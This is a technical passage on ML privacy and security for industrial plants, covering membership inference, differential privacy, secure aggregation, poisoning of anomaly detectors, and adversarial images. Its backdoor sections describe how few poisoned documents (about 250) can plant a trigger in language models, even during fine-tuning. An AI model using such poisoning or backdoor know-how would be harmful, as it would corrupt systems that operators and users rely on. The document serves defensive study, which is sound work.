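Actual attacks tell a similar story, with a warning attached. de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, attacked models from a red-team exercise that the US standards institute NIST ran in 2025. The models predict the colour of soybean seed coats from genes. For one client, the attacker's test set held 13 members and 103 non-members. These are the members found at a 1% false-positive rate:

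| Attack | No protection | $\varepsilon=200$ | $\varepsilon=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified likelihood-ratio attack | 12 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Combination of seven attack models and the loss | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

Running only the likelihood-ratio attack would have made $\varepsilon=200$ look safe. The zero detection rates at $\varepsilon=10$ are more encouraging, but with only 13 members, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%.

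*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* makes a stronger case for adding noise even when the formal privacy guarantee is too weak to be useful. In its case studies, differentially private training tuned for high accuracy consistently beat defences that offer no proof of privacy, even though its formal $\varepsilon$ could exceed $10^8$. *Stolen Memories* (2019), which tested attacks with access to the internals of protected models, reached the opposite conclusion, that the practical benefit of large $\varepsilon$ values "cannot be taken for granted".

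What the attacker can see explains much of this disagreement. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) found that an attacker who watches every model update can come close to the proven limit, even on ordinary data. The server in a federation sees all the updates unless something hides them, so a factory that doesn't trust the server should plan around the formal limit. Measured attacks are a reasonable guide to the risk from an outsider who can only query the finished model, though they should include several kinds of attack.

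The same tests can check whether software meets the $\varepsilon$ its supplier advertises. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) describes the procedure. An auditor trains models repeatedly with and without one record, has an attacker guess whether each model was trained on it, and converts the error rates into the smallest $\varepsilon$ consistent with them. If the attacker reliably detects 40% of members at a 1% false positive rate, the true $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 40\approx 3.7$, so a supplier who promised 1 has a bug or a faulty proof. *Tight Auditing* reduced the number of training runs to two and found bugs that earlier audits had missed.

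### What counts as one record

Sensor data has no natural unit for differential privacy to protect. Suppose a plant logs one reading per second and the training procedure protects each reading with $\varepsilon=0.1$, a strong guarantee. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) states the basic rule for groups, which is that a change to $t$ records multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $t$ (and also increases $\delta$ if it isn't zero). An hour-long stoppage spans 3,600 readings, so the guarantee for the whole stoppage is only $\varepsilon=360$. The actual leak may be much smaller than this upper bound, but the bound is too high to guarantee any meaningful protection.

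Overlapping windows cause the same problem on a smaller scale. In Johansson and colleagues' electricity data, most hourly values appear in 120 windows. If training protected each window with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the guarantee for one of those values would weaken to $\varepsilon=12$.

To protect a unit larger than a single window, the trainer clips the combined contribution of all the unit's data. For a production run, the trainer combines the gradients from all its windows, clips the result once, and adds noise scaled to the clipping limit. For a factory, the trainer clips the factory's whole update.

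| Protected unit | What an attacker can't confirm | What stays exposed | Units to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The value at one moment | Anything that lasts longer | Often millions |
| Production run | A trial on one batch, or one failed run | A recipe that many runs share | Hundreds or thousands |
| Factory | Whether the factory took part, and its own habits | What the factories have in common | Often fewer than ten |

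The last column shows why firms can't simply protect the whole factory. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and the noise on each has standard deviation $C$. The noise vector is then about $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times C=100C$ long. If six factories each send an update of length at most $C$, the sum of their updates is at most $6C$ long, far smaller than the noise. The sum for a batch of 2,000 production runs could reach $2{,}000C$. More rounds let some of the noise average out, but every round also adds to the total $\varepsilon$. *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) cites earlier work on language models that protected each user with an acceptable loss of accuracy. But a language model can have a huge number of users, while a group of suppliers can't recruit more members to reduce the relative effect of the noise.

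Designers can easily choose a unit of protection that doesn't match the risk they want to prevent. Hernandez and colleagues worry that updates could reveal a site's unusually high failure rate, but they protect individual records and say they do not try to hide whether a site takes part. A failure rate depends on many records, and under the group privacy rule, a total ε of 3.7 for one record becomes 74 for 20 failure records.

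### Adding updates without seeing them

Differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals about its training data. Secure aggregation hides each factory's update from the server, which can read every update in ordinary federated learning. In the usual version, each pair of factories agrees on a random number called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates.

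Suppose factories A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1. (A real update has thousands of numbers, and each gets its own masks.) A and B agree on the mask 20, A and C on 35, and B and C on 50. They reduce every result modulo 100, so −84 becomes 16.

| Factory | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +20, +35 | 59 |
| B | 7 | −20, +50 | 37 |
| C | 1 | −35, −50 | 16 |

The server adds 59, 37 and 16 to get 112, then keeps the last two digits, 12, which is the correct sum. Because the masks are random, each number it received was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so on its own it reveals nothing. Each pair of factories exchanges cryptographic keys, derives a short shared seed from them, and expands the seed into as many masks as the update needs, as *DisAgg* (2026) explains. The factories therefore don't have to send each other long lists of masks.

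If C's connection fails after the others have sent their numbers, C's masks no longer cancel. The factories therefore hold shares of one another's secrets in advance, from which the server can rebuild the missing masks. But if C is only late and its number arrives after the server has rebuilt its masks, the server can work out C's update. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes how each factory prevents this by also adding a private mask of its own. The server is allowed to learn C's private mask or its pairwise masks, but never both. This is a lot of work with thousands of phones, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of participants, but six suppliers have only 15 pairs.

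The sum of 12 still reveals something about the individual updates. C knows its own update, so it knows the other two add up to 11. If A and C share their updates with each other, they can work out that B sent 7. With only two factories, each would learn the other's update exactly. And if C skips the next round while A and B send much the same as before, the drop in the total roughly reveals C's update. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* tests joint training with secure parameter aggregation across three chemical plants. If those plants use masks like these and see the aggregate, each plant's update stays secret only if the other two don't combine what they know.

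Summing updates makes gradient inversion harder, since three updates computed from four records each amount to a batch of 12. It doesn't protect against attacks on the finished model, which work just as they would if the server had seen every update. It also helps a participant hide a malicious update, as *SAFELearning* (2021) points out.

Secure aggregation reduces the noise needed for differential privacy. If each of three factories has to protect its own update, each adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise in the sum has variance $3\sigma^2$. If secure aggregation hides the separate updates, each factory can add noise with variance $\sigma^2/3$, which gives the sum the required variance of $\sigma^2$. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) combines the two techniques in this way. This reduction assumes that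 the factories don't collude, because two that do can subtract their own noise from the sum and leave the other factory protected by a variance of only $\sigma^2/3$.

Alternatively, a trusted execution environment (an isolated part of a processor) can collect the updates and add the noise once. *Private Computation Space* (2026) tested this in agriculture. In a fine-tuning task, adding noise centrally was workable. When each client added its own noise, the joint model did worse than models that sites trained alone.

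### The price in accuracy

The largest public test is VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained from the start with differential privacy. Its guarantee is $\varepsilon\le 2$ for a sequence of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,000 training steps with about 518,000 text sequences in each. Batches that large make the noise tolerable, and few factories can train with batches of similar size.

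Sinha and colleagues tested for memorised text by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. They found none, while every earlier Gemma model without this protection had reproduced some. The guarantee is weaker for repeated documents, because it counts each copy separately and training could include the same document up to seven times. By the group rule, seven copies of a one-sequence document are protected only at $\varepsilon=14$.

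VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Compared with the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size, it scored slightly lower on a test of social common sense (46.2% against 49.3%) but much lower on trivia questions (11.2% against 39.8%). Private training limits what a model can learn from a few sequences, which could explain the larger gap on trivia if each fact appears in few training documents. Gemma 3 also has a newer training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports factuality scores on science topics of 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3. A maintenance assistant that makes up facts more often could do a plant more harm than a leaked note.

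A firm that fine-tunes an existing model may need to apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, because the plant's own notes are in the fine-tuning data. As Sinha and colleagues point out, this leaves the original training text unprotected.

The most relevant results for industrial data come from Hernandez and colleagues' experiment on simulated pumps. Four sites shared 1,600 training records with 13 measurements each, and the model had to tell healthy pumps from three kinds of fault. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ per round over 150 rounds, or about 0.12 in total by their formula, every private method performed poorly. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ per round, or about 2.5 in total, their method came close to the non-private version. This is promising, but the data are simulated, and the classifier is linear with only 52 parameters, which limits how much noise can accumulate.

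The same method did much worse on small benchmark datasets, where each site had at most a few dozen records. The table shows one of these results alongside de Carvalho Bertoli's soybean models, where guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

| Test | Protection per record | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues, wheat seeds | $\varepsilon\approx3.7$ in total | F1 of 0.98 | F1 of 0.73 |
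| de Carvalho Bertoli, soybean genes | $\varepsilon=200$ | About 93% accuracy | 80–85% |
| de Carvalho Bertoli, soybean genes | $\varepsilon=10$ | About 93% accuracy | 16–47% |

Neither attack found anyone at $\varepsilon=10$, but the soybean model could barely learn at that setting. The attacks may have failed because the model had learned little that could leak.

A factory deciding whether to join a federation should compare the private joint model with the one it could train alone. In *Federated Learning for Financial Forecasting* (2025), which used stock-market data, local models averaged 71% accuracy and the joint model with strong noise reached 58%, so every participant would have given up some privacy for a worse forecast. How the two would compare on a real production line is still unknown. The nearest evidence here comes from simulated pumps, crops and share prices, none of which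 has a plant's mix of long sensor series and very few failures.

### Judging a supplier's claim

A supplier may promise that its software makes it impossible to identify anyone in a dataset. In March 2025, NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) to help buyers assess such promises. The guidelines arrange the relevant factors in a pyramid and describe "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working software. Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023) describes the draft version's pyramid, which has $\varepsilon$ at the top. The middle covers the algorithms and whether the code implements them correctly, and the base covers how exposed the data is, including access control and whom the system has to trust.

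That order suits a plant well, because a predictor with $\varepsilon=1$ does not protect the historian database behind it. According to *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025), SP 800-226 regards values up to 1 as strong, but even a low value means little until the supplier states which unit it protects, whether it covers the whole training run, and what $\delta$ is. Buyers should also ask how the supplier chose its settings. Hernandez and colleagues tuned theirs for the benchmark datasets on the training data, but their privacy total counts only the training rounds and omits whatever the tuning revealed.

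### Synthetic data and collecting less

A company can also train a generator on its real records and share only the artificial records it produces. NIST lists this among the techniques for removing identities from data. It isn't private by itself, because the generator can memorise its training data, as the ordinary Gemma models did. A generator trained on three failure logs may output something very close to one of them. If the company trains the generator with differential privacy, the guarantee covers every record it generates, however many there are. However, the noise will probably distort or remove the rare failures, which are usually the records the partners wanted.

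Collecting less data is cheaper, and it also protects the historian. A record that the plant never stored, or deleted before training, can't leak from the model. The plant can drop channels that the predictor doesn't need, delete old data, or store one-minute averages instead of readings every second. Averaging reduces an hour of readings from 3,600 values to 60, so at $\varepsilon=0.1$ per value, the total $\varepsilon$ for the hour falls from 360 to 6. That is still too high to guarantee much privacy, and a two-second fault may not show up in the average. Dropping a channel also achieves little if a correlated channel reveals the same information, as an outlet's flow meter does for the pump behind it.

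## Contaminated, poisoned and backdoored training data

Even if a plant keeps its training data secret, wrong records in that data can produce a bad model. Contamination means the presence of wrong or malicious records in training data, whether accidental or deliberate. Poisoning is deliberate contamination, and it can be used to insert a backdoor activated by a trigger such as a small mark on a part.

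Data can also change through ordinary process drift. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) defines concept drift as a change in the distribution of data over time. When a worn pump starts moving less water, the new readings are correct and a detector should learn them. But slow poisoning also looks like a gradual move away from the old normal, so an engineer may not be able to tell the two apart from the data alone. The paper also shows that common drift detectors miss the drift in some data streams, so monitoring for drift doesn't settle the matter either.

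In the hardest case, the people training the model act in good faith. Suppose intruders freeze a tank's reported level at 700 mm one day in March, and nobody marks the period in the historian. In June an engineer exports the spring's records as normal operation. The file contains exactly what the historian received, and the engineer has done nothing unusual, but the new detector learns from it that a frozen level is normal.

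### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, from August 2026, measured how much harm such records do. The researchers trained eleven anomaly detectors on normal readings from SWaT, the Singapore water plant, and then trained them again on contaminated copies. They contaminated the data in three ways:

- Random injection added randomly chosen attack readings, labelled as normal.
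- Similarity-targeted injection added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
- Feature noise replaced some normal readings with noisy versions.

Contamination equalled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the size of the clean training set. Validation and test data stayed clean, and the researchers used the validation data, which included labelled attacks, to choose a new threshold for each contaminated detector. The table gives averages over three runs. Its last column shows the largest fall in F1 across the twelve combinations of method and amount.

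| Detector | What its score depends on | F1, clean training | Attacks missed, clean training | Worst loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | How well a network reconstructs a sequence of 30 readings | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| LOF | Density around the 20 nearest training readings | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Angles to the 10 nearest training readings | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| AE | How well a network reconstructs a single reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
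| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| SVM | A boundary around the training readings | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | The main directions in which training readings vary | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| HBOS | A histogram for each channel | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| CBLOF | Distance to clusters of training readings | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| IForest | How quickly random splits isolate the reading | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
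| MCD | Distance from a trimmed centre | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Random injection at 1% reversed the ranking. F1 fell from 0.876 to about 0.398 for LOF, from 0.848 to 0.335 for KNN, from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD and from 0.881 to 0.440 for LSTM-AE. F1 for the simpler autoencoder (AE) fell more slowly, to about 0.566 at 10%. Based on the study's numbers, 1% is roughly 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes of data from a historian that records every second.

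Neighbourhood methods fail because a few bad records can change the score completely. Suppose normal tank levels lie between 500 and 800 mm and an attack produces a reading of 1,100 mm. KNN measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training reading, which is at least 300 mm, so it raises an alarm. If the training set contains five attack readings near 1,100 mm, that distance drops almost to zero. The hundreds of thousands of correct readings don't help, because the score depends only on the five nearest readings.

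PCA summarises the whole training set, so each record has little influence. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the readings by half the range adds about $0.01\times0.99\times0.5^2\approx0.0025$ to a channel's variance. A pump that runs half the time has a variance of 0.25, a hundred times as much, so the main directions hardly change. Adding 1% of records can raise a bar in an HBOS histogram by at most one percentage point. Each IForest tree uses only 256 readings, of which two or three would be contaminated.

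A detector can be stable and still miss many attacks. Contamination didn't worsen IForest's results, but IForest missed 42% of attack readings even when trained on clean data. PCA and SVM look like the best compromise in this test, and PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 264 seconds for KNN.

The collapse at 1% may overstate what one mislabelled attack would do to a neighbourhood method. For every detector except LSTM-AE, the researchers divided the readings at random, so the injected readings came from the same attacks as the test readings, often only a minute or so apart. This is a fair test of detecting a repeated attack, but not a new one. SWaT's ten-hour disruption may also matter a lot, because a detector that learned to accept that one event could miss about two thirds of the attack readings. LOF, KNN and ABOD did miss more than about 70% in at least one setting. Separate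 results for each attack would show whether the long disruption is the explanation.

Similarity-targeted injection was often milder at low amounts but severely damaged LOF, KNN and ABOD at 10%. At that level, it must use almost 28,000 of the roughly 38,000 available attack readings, so it is no longer very selective. Feature noise did little harm, but the noise's standard deviation was only 15% of each channel's. The study didn't test sensors that read too high for weeks, which is a different problem from noise.

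The study is also limited because all its data come from one plant, the researchers didn't tune every detector equally, and they didn't test poison optimised against a particular model. Using clean validation data also favours the defender, since an export that mislabels an attack would probably put some of that attack's data in the validation set too.

### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

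*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who exploits regular retraining. The attacker controls one sensor and wants to report a false tank level later without raising an alarm. The plant retrains only on readings that raised no alarm, so the attacker can't insert the final attack straight away. Instead, the attacker sends false readings that move towards it in small steps, and each retraining makes the detector accept readings slightly closer to the final attack.

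The detector in these tests is an autoencoder, which compresses readings and reconstructs them. It compares each reconstruction $\hat{x}_k$ with the actual readings $x_k$ and raises an alarm if

$$\min_{k}\ \lVert \hat{x}_k-x_k\rVert_\infty>\tau,$$

which means that the worst channel's error must exceed the threshold $\tau$ at every moment of a short window. Suppose the attack moves a level by 1.0 and, as a simplification, each retraining fully adopts the latest false value. With $\tau=0.2$, steps of 0.19 bring the detector close enough after five retrainings. With $\tau=0.05$, steps of 0.049 take twenty. A real detector also trains on older data, so it moves more slowly than this.

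Kravchik and colleagues tested the method on seven SWaT attacks. When the detector processed two readings at a time, poisoning succeeded for all seven. When it processed 30, a simple version of the method still succeeded for six, using 5 to 39 poisoned stretches of data. These detectors modelled only three or four signals each. To poison a detector for the whole plant, an attacker would have to keep more relationships between signals consistent.

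An earlier paper, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), had reached the opposite conclusion, finding that an autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant SWaT attacks. Later the same year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reported successful poisoning on the same plant's data, and the 2022 paper extends that work. A detector that withstands the poisoning methods tested in one paper may well fail against later methods.

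The 2022 paper also tested poisoning on a simulated chemical plant, where the attack was much harder because the plant reacts to false readings. Its controllers responded to the poisoned readings and disturbed other signals, and the poison could shut the plant down too early. The researchers had to train one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict shutdowns. Using both models, they poisoned the detector for all four attacks they tried. Alarms fell to zero in three cases and from 349 to 71 in the fourth, where the remaining alarms came too late to help.

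The attacker's complete knowledge of the detector mattered. Poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 configurations tested against a detector that used a convolutional network instead. It still reduced that detector's error signal by a similar amount, so an attacker's not knowing the model gives only partial protection.

Kravchik and colleagues found three useful countermeasures:

- A lower threshold forces smaller steps. On SWaT, the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without false alarms.
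- Longer sequences usually require more poison. The cost was a 2–4% lower detection score.
- Two detectors with different sequence lengths are harder to poison together. In one test on artificial data, poisoning them separately took 8 and 5 poisoned stretches, and poisoning both took 62.

### Backdoors in language models

In the water plant, poisoning made a detector accept one kind of attack. A backdoor gives the attacker a switch. Imagine an inspection model that accepts a part if its score is positive:

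$$\text{score}=2-5\times\text{crack}+6\times\text{mark}.$$

A sound part scores 2 and passes. A cracked part scores −3 and fails, but with the attacker's mark it scores 3 and passes. Testing can't reveal the mark's effect if no part in the test set carries the mark. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) explains that the model learns this shortcut because the mark predicts the label so well in the poisoned examples.

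*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a language model. In this joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training text.

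One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it does little to weaken the link. In a separate test, further training on clean data did weaken a backdoor, but slowly. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

A manufacturer is more likely to fine-tune an existing model on its own documents, so the study's fine-tuning results are more relevant to it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed, and the pattern was the same for GPT-3.5-turbo. A company therefore can't assume that a large archive will dilute a few hundred poisoned documents.

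The figure of 250 doesn't apply to maintenance records. It comes from training from scratch with a very simple target behaviour. The fine-tuning tests taught models to comply with harmful requests, using questions and answers rather than maintenance notes, and both models are now old. Access also differs, because anyone can publish a web page but only staff and contractors can write to a plant's work-order system. However, a contractor might routinely file 250 work orders in a year. Those would be 5% of an archive of 5,000, so a reviewer would have a better chance of spotting them than in web-scale data.

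*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) is closer to plant work and reports that poisoned training data caused a language model to misclassify security alerts. A plant that used a language model to sort its alarms would face the same risk.

### Backdoors in inspection and fault detection

The standard image backdoor, BadNets, stamps a small patch on some training images and changes their labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes its success rate as very high and its accuracy on clean images as normal. The survey also covers attacks on object detectors, which locate objects in an image. Some of these attacks make the detector miss an object. In a factory, the equivalent would be an inspection model missing a scratch.

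There seems to be little direct evidence from production lines. *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026) comes fairly close with a model that detects mushrooms, and its attack scenario includes outsourced development. That scenario would apply to many factories, which buy inspection models from integrators and never see the training data. For sensor data, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, report successful backdoors in fault detection for electrical utilities with 10% of the data poisoned, though an attacker would need a lot of access to poison that much.

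Many defences against image backdoors assume one label per picture, and *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that they don't transfer to object detectors. A buyer should therefore ask whether a backdoor scanning tool works for a camera that locates several defects in each image. Retraining or pruning a suspect model can remove a backdoor, but according to the robot-arm study this is impractical for robots in continuous operation. Either method should be easier to use on an inspection camera with regular maintenance stops.

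### Provenance, hold-out sets and filtering

Provenance records show where training data came from and what has happened to them since. A plant can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each export, sign it, and record who made the export, which periods it covers and which models used it. If anyone later changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. This protects against tampering in storage, which *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* lists among its reasons for integrity controls.

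Signatures alone wouldn't have helped with the frozen tank level, because those readings were authentic copies of what the historian received. They also wouldn't stop Kravchik and colleagues' attacker, who falsifies a reading before it reaches the controller. In both cases, a record linking data to models is more useful, because a plant that discovers an intrusion can find and retrain every model trained on data from that period. The plant may discover the intrusion late. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* cites a finding by Dragos, an industrial security company, that ransomware groups spent a mean of 42 days inside operational networks. A plant that retrains monthly on its latest data could easily have trained on the intruders' readings by then. Waiting two or three months before using new data would reduce this risk, but the detector would adapt to drift more slowly.

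A trusted hold-out set is a small collection of checked records that never enters training. For anomaly detectors, it has to contain attacks, because a contaminated detector accepts too much as normal and may look better than before on purely normal data, where it raises fewer alarms. Engineers could simulate attacks, for example by freezing or shifting recorded levels, and test the detector on them after every retraining. This would catch a general collapse in detection like LOF's. It could miss poisoning aimed at an attack that isn't in the set, and it would miss a backdoor unless the set happened to include the trigger.

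A trusted set can also help find the bad records. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) tracks how the model's error on each training example changes during training, removes examples whose pattern differs from that of known clean ones, and retrains from scratch. The paper reports success against several simultaneous poisoning attacks where existing defences failed. However, it is aimed at large datasets from the internet. In industrial data, records of rare machine faults might also show unusual patterns and be removed.

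Outlier filtering is the simplest defence. *Security and Privacy of Digital Twins for Advanced Manufacturing* (2024) describes a version that removes training points likely to skew the model, but warns that backdoors are hard to find by conventional means. A plant could also run its old detector over new data and drop whatever raises an alarm. A clean LOF detector would remove about 86% of SWaT's attack readings this way, leaving mostly those it already misses. But gradual poisoning defeats this filter by keeping every false reading just below the threshold. The filter also removes readings from new kinds of normal operation, which were the reason for retraining.

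### Limiting what one factory can do to a joint model

In federated learning, nobody can inspect the other sites' data. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (2024) notes that one malicious participant can force any result under plain averaging. If four honest factories send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2 for some parameter and the fifth sends −14.2, the average is −2.

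Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme updates. The median of those five numbers is 1.0. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and also gives 1.0. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours, norm clipping shortens long updates, and FLTrust gives more weight to updates that resemble one computed from the server's own clean data.

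Most of these rules work best when honest updates are similar, but factories often differ. Suppose the honest values are −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with a median of 1.0. A malicious factory that also sends −1 lowers the median to 0.5 with an update identical to an honest one. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that some robust methods lose performance when sites have different data. A rule that discards unusual updates could also exclude the one honest plant that has seen a rare failure.

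*PriRoAgg* (2024) points out that an attacker can keep a model update below a size limit and still plant a backdoor. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* tested seven aggregation rules on updates trained on physically impossible water data. Four of the rules accepted between 73% and 100% of these updates.

### When the server can't see the updates

With secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of the updates, so the masking that keeps honest factories' updates private also hides a malicious one. In the earlier example with three factories, C had an update of 1 and sent the masked number 16. If C's update were 61 instead, it would send 76, which looks just as random. The total would rise from 12 to 72, but the server couldn't tell which factory was responsible or compute a median, because it never has the separate values.

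*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes this conflict and discusses range proofs as one possible answer. A range proof lets a factory prove that its update is within a limit without revealing the update. This proof would stop the −14.2 above, but not a small update that contains a backdoor.

Another approach is to group participants at random. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo, 2021) uses secure aggregation to hide the updates within each group, and the server applies a robust rule to the group averages. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) uses a similar idea. Random grouping suits thousands of phones better than six suppliers. Six suppliers make three pairs, and each pair's sum hides very little. Two malicious suppliers would be in different pairs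 four times out of five, and would then corrupt two of the three averages and therefore the median.

Cryptography also lets servers apply the robust rule to updates they can't see. In *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020), factories split their updates into secret shares, and a single server uses the results of computations on the shares to pick out suspicious updates. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) divides the work between two servers, and the factories have to trust them not to pool their information. *PriRoAgg* reveals only combined statistics about the updates. These methods preserve more privacy, but at best the robust rule works as well as it would on visible updates. They don't help if the malicious update looks ordinary.

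*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* checks the training data instead. Each plant uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that sampled rows obey relations such as conservation of mass, without revealing anything else about the readings. The check rejected none of 25 honest batches. The researchers also had malicious plants replay recorded attacks as normal data, much like the mislabelled export. With nine relations, the check prevented 78% (uncertainty range 57% to 97%) of the resulting loss in detection of the targeted attacks. What the check can detect depends on what the plant measures, and with the nine relations it detected only 20 of SWaT's 35 attacks.

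A dishonest plant could also submit genuine data for the proof and train on different data. A proof of the whole training process would prevent that, but it requires billions of arithmetic constraints per training step, which still takes far too much computation.

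## What counts as an adversarial sample

An attacker who can't reach a model's training data may still be able to alter the inputs it receives in use. An adversarial sample is an input altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that a model misjudges it. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the honest input, and $c(x)$ the correct answer about the part or plant that $x$ describes. The permitted set $S(x)$ contains every altered version of $x$ that the attacker may use. Then $x'$ is an adversarial sample if

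$$f(x)=c(x),\qquad x'\in S(x),\qquad c(x')=c(x),\qquad f(x')\neq c(x').$$

The model must classify the original input correctly, because otherwise the alteration didn't cause the mistake. The alteration also must not change the correct answer. If a supplier edits a scratch out of a part's photograph, the part is still defective, whereas polishing the scratch out of the part itself repairs it, so a model that then accepts the part is right.

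Whoever runs the test fixes the permitted set. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, let every pixel change by at most $\epsilon=8/255$, about 3% of the range from black to white, to keep the picture's meaning intact. They define the adversarial example as the picture in this set that maximises the model's error $\ell$:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\ell(x';y),$$

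where $y$ is the correct label. Under this definition every picture has an adversarial example, even if the model still judges it correctly.

A real attacker doesn't have to keep changes within $\epsilon$. Someone who can edit the image file could replace it with a photograph of a good part. A small limit is realistic if staff or other software also check the pictures. Otherwise it is mainly a way to measure how fragile a model is. A plant that wants to know its own risk should derive the permitted set from which sensors or surfaces an attacker can reach and which values the attacker can produce there.

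### Why small changes add up

Suppose an inspection model accepts a part if its score is positive. The score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A cracked part scores −2. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.03, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so every change pushes the score the same way. The score rises by

$$10{,}000\times0.01\times0.03=3,$$

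and the model accepts the cracked part with a score of 1.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically add up to about $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times0.01\times0.03=0.03$, so the score stays very close to −2. The aligned change moves the score about 100 times as far, and for $n$ pixels the ratio is about $\sqrt{n}$. A camera can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail on an altered image that looks no noisier.

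Neural networks behave almost linearly over small enough changes to their input. In projected gradient descent, an attacker who knows the network's parameters computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value helps the attack, takes a small step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats.

### Altered pictures of parts

Nafez and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps against models that detect defects in photographs of industrial products. The table shows some of their AUC results on two public image collections, MVTec AD and VisA. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

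| Detector | MVTec AD, clean | MVTec AD, attacked | VisA, clean | VisA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.991 | 0.039 | 0.951 | 0.017 |
| ReContrast | 0.995 | 0.000 | 0.975 | 0.067 |
| GLASS | 0.999 | 0.067 | 0.988 | 0.072 |
| GeneralAD | 0.992 | 0.137 | 0.959 | 0.145 |
| ZARND, an earlier robust design | 0.716 | 0.110 | 0.677 | 0.093 |
| PatchGuard | 0.881 | 0.711 | 0.885 | 0.743 |

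An AUC of 0.039 means that a defective part scores higher than a good one only about 4% of the time, which is much worse than guessing. The attack does this by lowering the scores of defective parts and raising those of good ones. A supplier of bad parts would have no reason to raise the scores of good ones.

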